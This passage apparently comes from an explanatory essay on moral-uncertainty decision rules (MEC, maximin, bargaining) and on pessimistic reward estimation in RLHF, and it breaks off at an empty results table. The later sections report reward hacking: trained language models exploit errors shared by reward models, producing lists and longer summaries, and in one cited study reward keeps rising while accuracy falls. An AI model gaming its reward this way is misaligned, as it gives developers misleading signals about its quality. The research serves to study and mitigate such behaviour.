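The modern debate replaces these two values with choiceworthiness, a number for how good an option is according to one ethical theory. Let CW_i(a) be the choiceworthiness of option a under theory i, and let p_i be the agent's credence in that theory, meaning how probable the agent thinks it is. Three rules for choosing are:

- My Favourite Theory: choose the best option under the theory with the highest p_i.
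- Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC): maximize Σ_i p_i CW_i(a).
- Maximin: maximize the lowest CW_i(a) among all theories with positive credence.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend MEC. They think people should handle moral uncertainty the same way as uncertainty about facts, as Baker (2024) explains in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*.

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) use a story about a firefighting robot to compare the rules. In the room on the right, a person has collapsed and will die unless the robot holds back the flames. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, and there is a 50% chance they are at home. The robot has time for only one room. It has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that counts expected lives, and 1% in a deontological theory with a near-absolute duty to rescue someone in visible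 danger.

| | Utilitarianism (99%) | Deontology (1%) | Expected | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 | −10,000 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 | −1,000 |

The robot goes left under My Favourite Theory and right under MEC and maximin. Under MEC, it would go to the left room instead if the credence in deontology fell below 1 in 9,001. Under maximin, it goes right as long as that credence is positive, because deontology gives both options their lowest values.

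As with any maximin target, which theory controls the choice depends on where each theory's zero lies, and the "strictest" theory is the one whose scale sits lowest. If we add 11,000 to both deontological scores, utilitarianism gives the lower score for both options, and maximin sends the robot left.

Rescaling each theory to run from 0 to 1 would make the two rooms tie. Szabo and colleagues reject this here because they think the large deontological numbers reflect how strong the obligation really is. They assume all the theories already share a scale with the same zero point.

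### Kira's dinner

Maximin can also fail to give any guidance. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives an example in which Kira is choosing between three dishes. She has some credence in a rule against ever eating pork, and some in three utilitarian theories. One counts only the welfare of humans, another the welfare of vertebrates, and the third the welfare of all animals, including clams. Each utilitarian theory permits only the dish that produces the most of the welfare it counts. Kira herself would enjoy the pork pie most and the curry least.

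| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Linguine with clams | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Lentil curry | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |

Under My Favourite Theory, Kira chooses the pork pie. If she instead chooses the dish most likely to be permissible, she gets the linguine, at 50%. A worst-case rule over permissibility can't separate the dishes, because each is forbidden by at least one theory. Kira therefore lacks the safe course that tutiorism assumes.

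A lottery doesn't help much. If Kira maximizes her lowest chance of eating something permissible, she should give each dish a probability of one third. She would then have a one-third chance of eating pork, which she thinks is 60% likely to be wrong. A theory that forbids eating pork would presumably also forbid taking that chance.

Kira needs to know how wrong each choice would be. Newberry and Ord point out that little is at stake under Human Welfare, where the dishes differ mainly in how much she enjoys them. Suppose we give each theory's favorite dish a score of 0 and choose plausible numbers for the others:

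| | Human Welfare | Vertebrate Welfare | Animal Welfare | No Pork | Expected | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 0 | −100 | −100 | −1,000 | −240 | −1,000 |
| Linguine | −1 | 0 | −50 | 0 | −5.4 | −50 |
| Curry | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 | −2 |

Both maximin and MEC now select the curry. Newberry and Ord also expect MEC to choose it, even though it is the dish least likely to be permissible.

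### When a small credence decides

In the robot example, a theory with 1% credence overrides one with 99%. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and Szabo and colleagues defined it formally. A group of theories is dominant if the rule ranks the options exactly as it would with that group alone, and differently from how it would rank them with only the other theories. A rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options we start with, we can add a dominant group of theories with a total credence of at most k. A rule that is k-fanatical for every k, however small, is "Pascalian".

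The definition requires domination to be possible in every situation because occasional domination can be harmless. For example, if two theories with nearly equal credence recommend opposite actions, a third theory can reasonably break the tie.

Szabo and colleagues also propose two less fanatical rules. The k-trimmed mean discards each option's lowest and highest scores, up to a total credence of k at each end, and averages the rest. The weighted median is the score with at most half of the credence above it and at most half below it.

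| Rule | Robot's choice | What Szabo and colleagues proved |
|---|---|---|
| MEC | Right | Pascalian |
| Maximin | Right | Pascalian |
| k-trimmed mean | Left, with k = 10% | Fanatical only for credences above k |
| Weighted median | Left | Not k-fanatical for any k below 1/2 |

For MEC, the proof adds a theory whose scores are divided by its own credence. Multiplying by the credence in the average cancels this division, so a large enough gap between the theory's scores outweighs everything else. For maximin, it is enough to add a theory that scores every option below the lowest score any existing theory gives. This theory then supplies every minimum, and its ranking becomes the agent's ranking. (The published proof mistakes the lowest-ranked action for the highest-ranked one, but the theorem holds once we correct this.)

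The results for the other two rules are weaker than they sound. To show that a rule isn't fanatical, Szabo and colleagues need only one situation in which no low-credence theory can dominate. In the situation they use, one theory keeps more than half of the credence, so the median always comes from that theory.

In other situations, a theory with little credence can still determine the median. Suppose option A scores 100 and option B scores 0 under one theory with 49% credence, while A scores 0 and B scores 1 under another with 49%. Under a third theory, with 2%, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.3. Both medians come from the third theory, so the agent chooses B, although A is better by 100 under one of the main theories and worse by only 1 under the other.

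The median is also insensitive to large stakes. If someone has 51% credence that an action is harmless and 49% that it is murder, only the score for "harmless" counts. Szabo and colleagues therefore suggest a moderate amount of trimming as a compromise.

### Low values and enormous stakes

MEC and maximin are both Pascalian, but different kinds of theory dominate them. A theory's influence under MEC depends on its credence multiplied by the differences between its scores, while under maximin only the level of its scores matters. Suppose the robot has one-in-a-million credence in a further theory that scores the left room at −20,000 and the right room at −20,001. This theory changes the difference between the rooms' expected scores by only a millionth of a point, but it sets the minimum score for both rooms, so a maximin robot goes left.

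The reverse happens in an example from Baker. Two options score 10 and 5 under a moderate theory, and 5 and 1,000,000 under a fanatical theory with a credence of 0.00001. MEC selects the second option, by about 15 to 10. Maximin ranks the options equally because both have a minimum of 5, and it would still do so if the million were a trillion.

Baker compares MEC's problem to Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for a wallet. An agent that maximizes expected value may hand the wallet over because even a tiny chance of such a reward has a high expected value. A maximin agent ignores the promise but obeys a threat, however incredible, if the threatened outcome is bad enough. Capping how good an option can be would therefore protect MEC from promises but would not protect maximin from threats.

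Infinite values cause problems for both rules. Baker notes that if an option is infinitely good under one theory and infinitely bad under another, its expected choiceworthiness is undefined. Maximin gives an answer if some option isn't infinitely bad under any theory. But if every option violates an absolute prohibition under some theory, they all tie at minus infinity, and the agent is in Kira's position again.

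### Arguments for moral caution

Some philosophers defend caution without going as far as maximin. Alexander Guerrero argued in 2007 that people who know they don't know whether an organism has significant moral status are blameworthy if they kill it, unless they think something of substantial moral importance compels them to. In 2011 Dan Moller argued that even someone convinced that abortion is permissible has a moral reason to avoid it, because the arguments for that view might be wrong and the mistake would be grave. The strength of this reason depends on how likely the action is to be wrong, how wrong it would be, and how much a person would have to give up to avoid it.

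Maximin has no exception like Guerrero's, and it doesn't use probabilities as Moller's version does. Moller's version is closer to MEC and to compensationism, a Catholic view that breaking a doubtful law requires a benefit proportional to the law's probability and gravity. Probabilists objected that this leads back to tutiorism whenever an action has no such benefit.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a modern version of the problem. George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car when a charity asks him to use the money to save a child's life. He is confident in a commonsense theory under which donating is admirable but optional. He also has some credence in Peter Singer's utilitarianism, under which keeping the money is seriously wrong. Both theories permit donating, but only the commonsense theory permits buying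 the car, so donating seems the safe choice however small his credence in Singer's theory.

Kaczmarek and colleagues find this conclusion too demanding, because the same argument applies to all of George's spare money. Their objection is essentially the old complaint about an intolerable burden. The argument also requires an option that every theory permits. If George gave even slight credence to a theory that required him to save for his family, donating would no longer be safe either.

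### Excluding theories and bounding scales

Ignoring theories below some credence threshold is a simple way to limit the strictest theory's influence. With a threshold of 5%, the robot considers only utilitarianism and goes left. But under maximin, a theory with 5.1% credence could still determine every choice, and would lose all its influence if its credence fell to 4.9%. With CVaR, the average over a worst fraction of cases, its influence would shrink gradually as its credence fell.

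Which theories a threshold excludes also depends on how we count them. In an example Newberry and Ord use against My Favourite Theory, someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, split equally between ten variants, and 10% in egoism. A threshold of 9.5% would exclude every variant of utilitarianism and leave only egoism. We could group the variants together, but then we would need a rule for which differences matter.

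Baker cites further objections to treating small probabilities as zero. A gamble with a tiny chance of doom and a near-certain gain of a penny would be treated as a sure gain of a penny. Such rules also either reject options that are better in every case or expose the agent to a series of trades that is certain to lose money.

Another possibility is to exclude only theories we know to be false. Baker replies that we don't know this about many high-stakes theories, including absolute prohibitions and "amplifications". An amplification of a theory ranks all options as the original does, for the same reasons, but multiplies all the stakes. Little evidence could distinguish a theory from its amplification, and a sharp cutoff would require us to know that one amplification is false while a nearly identical one might be true.

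Amplifications cause more trouble for maximin than Baker's argument requires. If we multiply utilitarianism's scores by 10,000, they become −10,000 and −20,000, and the maximin robot goes left if it has even a tiny credence in this version. If we then multiply the deontological scores by 100, it switches back. With positive credence in every amplification of both theories, neither room has a lowest score, so maximin can't rank them.

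We can also convert choiceworthiness to a bounded scale. Baker considers the function

U(x) = 100 tanh(x/100)

which is close to x for small values and never leaves the range from −100 to 100. An agent that maximizes expected U is no longer fanatical in Baker's example. The fanatical theory's million becomes 100, and the moderate theory's favorite wins by about 10 to 5. The robot also goes left, since both deontological scores become almost exactly −100.

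However, applying the same increasing function to every scale, as this conversion does, never changes maximin's choice. In the robot's case, the difference between the two minimums becomes tiny, but maximin selects the option with the higher minimum however small the difference is.

Bounded scales also hide differences in stakes. Suppose an option is better by 100,000 under a theory with 49% credence and worse by 10,000 under one with 51%. Baker finds it intuitive to choose this option, but on the bounded scale both differences are about 100, so the agent rejects it. An agent that is unsure about ethics should probably also be unsure whether to be this averse to risk, and the method doesn't include a way to deal with that doubt.

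### Giving each theory equal influence

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also discuss normalizing theories so that those with equal credence have equal influence. Their preferred method rescales the theories so that each one's scores have the same variance across the options. This prevents a theory from dominating just because its numbers are large.

Baker objects that normalization also removes real differences in stakes. Suppose someone is torn between Singer's demanding ethics and Dudeism, a self-described religion whose main advice is to take it easy. Intuitively, much more is at stake if Singer is right than if Dudeism is, but normalization gives both theories the same influence.

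Normalized rules can also lead to plans that are worse under every theory, as Gustafsson (2022) shows in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. Suppose someone has 50% credence in each of two theories, T1 and T2, and is about to read an argument that will raise one of these to 60%. The choice they then face depends on which theory the argument supports:

| | Risky option: T1, T2 | Safe option: T1, T2 |
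|---|---|---|
| If the argument supports T1 | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |
| If the argument supports T2 | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

My Favourite Theory selects the risky option both times. So does MEC if we rescale each theory to run from 0 to 1 over the available options, because the option preferred by the theory with more credence then always scores highest. If T1 is true, the argument supports it 60% of the time, so choosing this way has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The expected value is the same if T2 is true. Always choosing the safe option is worth 4 under both theories.

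With the original scores, maximin selects the safe option both times. If we rescale the theories, it selects a coin flip between the two options and gets an expected 3.7 under each theory, which is also worse than 4. According to Gustafsson, this happens because rules without comparisons between theories can't account for the disfavored theory having three units at stake and the favored one only one.

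### Bargaining between theories

Instead of comparing scores directly, we can imagine that each theory has a representative and ask what the representatives would agree on. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a solution by the mathematician John Nash:

maximize over a: Π_i (CW_i(a) − d_i)^(p_i)

Here d_i is theory i's score for the disagreement point, the outcome if there is no deal. An agreement must be at least as good as the disagreement point under every theory. Taking logarithms turns the formula into the sum-of-logarithms rule suggested for the reduced-impact AI, with credences as weights and the disagreement point in place of the status quo. The theories therefore need no common scale. The rule favors compromises but, unlike maximin, takes credences into account.

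A rescue problem from Kaczmarek and colleagues shows the difference. Ten giraffes and 20 canaries are in separate flooding mineshafts. An agent can block one shaft, which saves every animal in it and drowns those in the other, or block neither, which saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. The agent has equal credence in Singer's view that all these lives count equally and Shelly Kagan's view that a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

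| | Singer | Kagan, giraffe = 1 | Lowest | Kagan, canary = 1 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 | 9 | 36 | 18 |

Maximin saves the giraffes if a giraffe is the common unit and the canaries if a canary is. Bargaining blocks neither shaft in both cases. Without a deal, each representative would have an even chance of deciding, which is worth 15 to Singer's representative and 7.5 to Kagan's, and blocking neither is better for both. Averaging also blocks neither with either unit. (Kaczmarek and colleagues' table gives 16 and 8 for this option, although the animals add up to 18 and 9. With their figures, averaging would save the canaries if a giraffe is the unit.)

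Bargaining makes fanaticism less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a theory under which disagreement would be terrible has little bargaining power. Suppose two options score 1 and 0 under a theory with 99% credence, and 0 and 1 under a theory with 1% credence. If disagreement scores −1,000 under the first theory and −1 under the second, Nash's formula selects the second option, which is better only under the theory with 1% credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no uniquely compelling choice of disagreement point.

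The result also depends on which decisions the representatives negotiate together. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and a commonsense theory.

| Utilitarian score, commonsense score | Kill one | Let two die |
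|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats this as a single decision, the bargain is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, because each representative concedes the issue that matters less to it. If she makes the decisions separately, there is nothing to trade, and she flips a coin for each. Her expected score under both theories is then 0 instead of 9. A maximin agent that is allowed to randomize has the same problem with these numbers.

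In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC. Their published paper, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, concludes that it is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior. Kaczmarek and colleagues respond to Jenny's problem by proposing that agents negotiate over whatever plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both questions at once, but nobody can decide on a plan for the rest of their life.

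Newberry and Ord's moral parliament is a related idea in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate as if a lottery weighted by votes would choose the outcome, but the option with the most votes actually wins. Because the delegates expect a lottery, even a large majority has a reason to compromise. Newberry and Ord think Kira's parliament would probably choose the curry. However, a parliament's choices can go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They cite a result by Nick Beckstead that any approach to uncertainty must be too reckless, too timid or intransitive in this way.

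### Dividing resources by credence

Kaczmarek and colleagues' own proposal gives each theory a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The theories' representatives may spend their shares as they like or make deals with each other, and the disagreement point is the outcome if they all spend their shares separately.

In one example, Jane is giving away her fortune. She has 60% credence in a theory under which a dollar for deworming children does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory under which the reverse is true. If she gives d percent to deworming, the result scores 100 + 4d under the first theory and 500 − 4d under the second. Under MEC she gives everything to deworming, and under maximin she divides the money equally. Under Kaczmarek and colleagues' proposal, she divides it in proportion to her credences, with 60%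 going to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens. If her credences were 99% and 1%, she would still divide the money equally under maximin, but under the proposal she would give soup kitchens only 1%.

Simple division can be wasteful. If half of a donation pays for fertility treatment and half for contraception, the effects may cancel out both under a theory on which creating happy people is good and under one on which creating anyone is bad. Deals solve this problem when a third option has some value under both theories. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' example, the representatives agree to spend everything on malaria nets, which maximin would also choose if the nets scored equally under both theories.

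The proposal also makes caution less demanding for George. If he has 10% credence in Singer's theory, he must donate at least 10% of his savings but may put the rest toward the car. How much he must donate depends on his credence, which tutiorism and maximin both ignore.

Some choices can't be divided, however. Suppose the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing two people is to push a man in front of it, and an agent has 10% credence that pushing him is right and 90% that it is seriously wrong. The representatives have nothing to trade, so under a proportional rule the agent would push the man with probability 10%. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They offer an alternative in which the agent takes the action with the highest probability under that rule, and so does not push the man.

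## From 2023: training language models on the lowest of several reward estimates

Philosophers can at least state the theories they are unsure about, but developers of language models have no formula for a good response and have to estimate one from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which one they prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Since 2023, researchers have tried training several reward models and using the lowest of their scores for each response to train the language model.

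### Why optimization finds overrated responses

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

A response whose reward is 1 higher than another's therefore wins about 73% of comparisons. Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, meaning that they look for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. They then train the language model, which is a policy π, to

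maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is a response, and π_ref is a reference policy, usually the model before this training. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference policy, and β sets the penalty for moving. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model unchanged. The developer samples n responses and returns the one with the highest reward.

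A reward model that predicts people's choices well can still be a bad target, because optimization favors responses with mistakenly high scores. Suppose all the sampled responses are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 2 responses is overrated by 0.56 on average, the highest-scoring of 100 by 2.5, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 by 3.9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated text as typical results.

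*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people and training smaller reward models on its choices. The gold score at first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then leveled off or fell.

How far it is safe to optimize depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the true reward can rise by at most

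σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Raising K beyond about log(pM) gains nothing and risks reward hacking. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, the best achievable gain grew roughly like √log M. At that rate, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 11%.

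### Every reward the comparisons can't rule out

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, gave a theoretical case for using the worst plausible reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights θ. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the weights by maximum likelihood, which gives θ̂.
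2. Form a confidence set of all the weights close enough to θ̂ that the comparisons can't rule them out.
3. Choose the policy with the highest worst-case value across this set.

If Δ is the policy's average features minus a fixed reference vector v, its worst-case value is

θ̂·Δ − c √(Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ)

where c sets the size of the confidence set and Σ records how well the comparisons cover each combination of features. The penalty is therefore small for familiar kinds of response and large for rare ones.

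Suppose people have compared responses A and B each with an ordinary response, whose reward we set to 0. A won 73 of 100 comparisons, and B won 3 of 4. We take two standard errors as the margin of uncertainty.

| | Estimated reward | Margin | Lowest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 73 wins out of 100 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| B: 3 wins out of 4 | 1.10 | 2.31 | −1.21 |

Maximum likelihood favors B, while the pessimistic rule favors A. If B had won 75 of 100 comparisons, its estimate would be the same, but its lowest plausible reward would be 0.64, so the pessimistic rule would also favor B.

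Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which the maximum-likelihood policy falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons people make. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with high probability, where n is the number of comparisons. This guarantee requires good data on the best responses but not on the bad ones. If people have rarely compared the best response with others, the pessimistic rule may reject it.

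The vector v sets the zero point. Comparisons give information only about differences in reward, so comparing two responses that share a feature gives no information about that feature's weight. Without v, uncertainty about this weight could make both responses look extremely bad. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as v.

Developers can't usually compute such a set for a neural network, and Zhu and colleagues treat the KL penalty as a rough substitute. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also uses the worst reward in a confidence region and assumes that rewards are linear.

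### Ensembles of reward models

A more practical approach is to train several reward models and treat them as the admissible set. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, the last of which penalizes disagreement among the models.

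Using an ensemble's minimum is more cautious than the rule of Zhu and colleagues, because it takes the lowest score for each response instead of the lowest average score for the whole policy. Suppose one response scores 10 and 0 under two reward models, and another scores 0 and 10. A policy that produces each half the time averages 5 under both models, but every response has a minimum of 0. But these minimums form a single reward function, so developers can train on it with ordinary methods.

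Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model setup, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a language model of 1.4 billion. Their ensembles had five reward models of 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The members trained on the same data and differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the training examples. In some tests, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among people.

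With best-of-n sampling and the 44-million-parameter models, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization even with 12,500 samples per prompt, while the mean showed it only with noisy labels.

In reinforcement learning, taking the minimum or penalizing variance reduced overoptimization, but Coste and colleagues eliminated it only after adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, they needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. Ensembles of four and five reward models did about equally well, and both did better than ensembles of three.

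As with any maximin target, the reward models in an ensemble need a common zero point before we take their minimum. Preference comparisons don't determine one, because the Bradley–Terry formula gives the same result if we add the same constant to a reward model's scores for every response to a prompt. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each compared pair toward zero.

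### Errors that every member shares

Taking the minimum protects against an overrated response only if at least one reward model gives that response a low score. In the following example, three reward models score three responses. The last column shows the mean score minus half the variance.

| | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
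| A | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
| B | 2 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 | −13.3 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8.3 | 8 | 8.2 |

B has a higher mean than A because of Model 1's mistake, but A has the higher minimum and the higher score under the variance penalty. C scores highest on all three measures, and the models' estimates differ less for C than for A.

More optimization makes a response like C more likely to turn up. If one response in a thousand is like C, a best-of-16 sample includes one about 1.6% of the time, and a best-of-4,000 sample about 98% of the time.

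Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors in practice. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every model into a reward model five times, with a different random seed each time. They could then compare ensembles of five reward models built from separately pretrained models with ensembles of five built from the same pretrained model.

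On ordinary test data the reward models were almost equally accurate. But when two 3-billion-parameter models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining and only 40% if they didn't. The table gives the share of prompts for which a larger reward model scored the selected response higher than one from the original language model. The ensembles again used 3-billion-parameter models.

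| Reward used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Shared pretraining, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Shared pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Separate pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Separate pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The mean did better than the minimum in every pair. For summaries, separate pretraining helped more than switching from the minimum to the mean, but for dialogue it helped less. The minimum did slightly better only in some tests with smaller reward models.

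None of the ensembles removed the errors that all members shared. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble's mean, about half of the dialogue responses contained lists, compared with about 8% of responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Training against the members individually produced similar changes, so taking their minimum would have given little protection.

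Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion than Coste and colleagues, partly because they used human preference data, which can have problems that don't appear when a gold model generates all the labels. Both studies used language models far smaller than current ones, but later research supports the concern about shared errors.

### Making the members differ

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors limit an ensemble. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean error is

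σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and no number of judges can reduce it below 0.5σ². In one audit, four reward models reduced the variance only about as much as 1.5 independent ones would.

They also prove that developers can't detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge gives lists 7 points too many, the scores are the same as those accurate judges would give if lists deserved the extra 7 points. To tell the two cases apart, developers need either additional assumptions about the judges or outside evidence, such as a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

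Pretraining each ensemble member separately makes the members more different, but it takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble that needs less, in which three output layers share the rest of one reward model. In its tests, this reduced overoptimization compared with a single output. But if the shared layers don't detect a problem in a response, none of the three outputs can give the response a lower score because of it.

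Even an ensemble of separate evaluators can fail under prolonged training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained against several evaluators improved at school mathematics problems at first. Later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, as had also happened with a single evaluator. Accuracy was checked against correct answers, independently of the evaluators, so this is fairly direct evidence that using different evaluators isn't enough by itself. A more capable model would probably find the evaluators' shared errors sooner, since it can produce a wider range of responses.

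Developers can also penalize unfamiliar responses, whether or not the reward models agree about them. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty about examples far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a separate measure of unfamiliarity from the reward in best-of-n sampling. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that ordinary best-of-n sampling suffers from reward hacking when n is large, and give a pessimistic alternative that doesn't get worse as n grows.

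### The mean or the minimum

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three ensemble rules from one formula:

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

This is the soft minimum with b = 1/β, so a large β gives roughly the mean and a small β roughly the minimum. The expectation is over the possible rewards of a single response. β can equal the weight on the KL penalty. If the possible rewards are Gaussian, the soft minimum is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

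They conclude that the mean is enough when the KL penalty is heavy, and that the minimum suits reward models that could be arbitrarily wrong. They recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, which contain too little information about the rest of the distribution. But subtracting variance can be far too pessimistic, as with Liampas's planners. With β = 1, response B in the earlier example gets −13.3, although its soft minimum is 2.8.

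Averaging works well when errors are independent and of similar size. If five members have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error in their mean has a standard deviation of 0.45. Their minimum is about 1.16 too low on average, which doesn't affect the choice if it applies equally to every response. But the minimum's error has a standard deviation of 0.67, so it ranks responses less reliably than the mean. The minimum works better when one member occasionally makes a large upward error, as Model 1 did with B.

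In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove, under what they call mild assumptions, that with an average of n reward models, the trained model's reward approaches the ideal level at a rate of 1/√n. This requires the errors to cancel out as n grows, so the result doesn't apply to errors that all the reward models share.

Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for combining the scores of five judges, including the minimum and the mean, by using each rule to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Using the minimum gave a correct answer for 10.8% of the problems and using the mean gave one for 10.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. The test was unlikely to show a clear winner, because the language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt and most problems had no correct answer among the 32. Together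 with the results of Eisenstein and colleagues, the test gives little reason to prefer the minimum in general.

### Robust rewards without an ensemble

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) lets an adversary choose any reward function in a broad class, not just one of a few trained reward models. Each choice carries a penalty that depends on how badly the function fits the comparisons.

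This work built on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons between responses without a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), where π_ref is the reference policy, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Developers can therefore write the reward in terms of the policy and fit the policy to the comparisons directly.

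When responses are rarely compared, DPO can teach the model to write a bad response that won by luck, or to stop writing a good one that lost by luck. Rashidinejad and Tian construct an example with three possible responses in which a single lucky win for a bad response makes DPO and several related methods fall short of the best policy by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This happens with a probability of at least about 10%, and a KL penalty doesn't prevent it.

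Their objective for dealing with lucky wins is

maximize over π: min over r of L(r) + η (E_π[r] − E_π′[r] + β H_w(π))

L(r) measures how badly r fits the comparisons, and η controls the adversary's influence. The baseline π′ can be the distribution of preferred responses in the data, and subtracting its reward cancels any constant added to r. The last term is a weighted entropy:

H_w(π) = −Σ_y w(y) π(y) log π(y)

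It rewards policies that spread probability over many responses. Rashidinejad and Tian set w(y) to 1 divided by the response's length, which discourages long responses and improves the theoretical guarantee.

Solving this directly would require training a policy and an adversary against each other. But under certain regularity conditions on the class of reward functions, the maximum and minimum can trade places. The adversary then picks a reward function first, and the policy responds to it. Ties between policies could cause trouble here, as they can in an MDP, but the entropy term leaves exactly one best policy π_r for each reward function, which satisfies

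r(y) = β w(y) (log π_r(y) + 1) + constant

Substituting this for r turns the whole problem into a single minimization over policies:

minimize over π_r: L(β(w log π_r + w)) − η E_π′[β w log π_r]

The first part fits the policy to the comparisons, and the second raises the probability of responses that people preferred. Developers can minimize both parts together like an ordinary training loss, without computing the adversary's reward function.

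The objective corrects the example with the lucky win but doesn't help in a second example with a lucky loss, where the initial model is already the best policy and the method makes it worse by more than 0.2. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore add dynamic labels. During training, the label for each compared pair moves gradually toward the value at which the pair would stop changing the model. A rare pair's label gets there before the model has changed much, so the model stays close to its initial preference. If the pair is common, the model learns the observed preference before the label reaches that value.

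They tested the method on language models with 8 billion parameters. The table gives win rates against responses from OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo on two sets of prompts. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for response length.

| | DPO | Robust objective | With dynamic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
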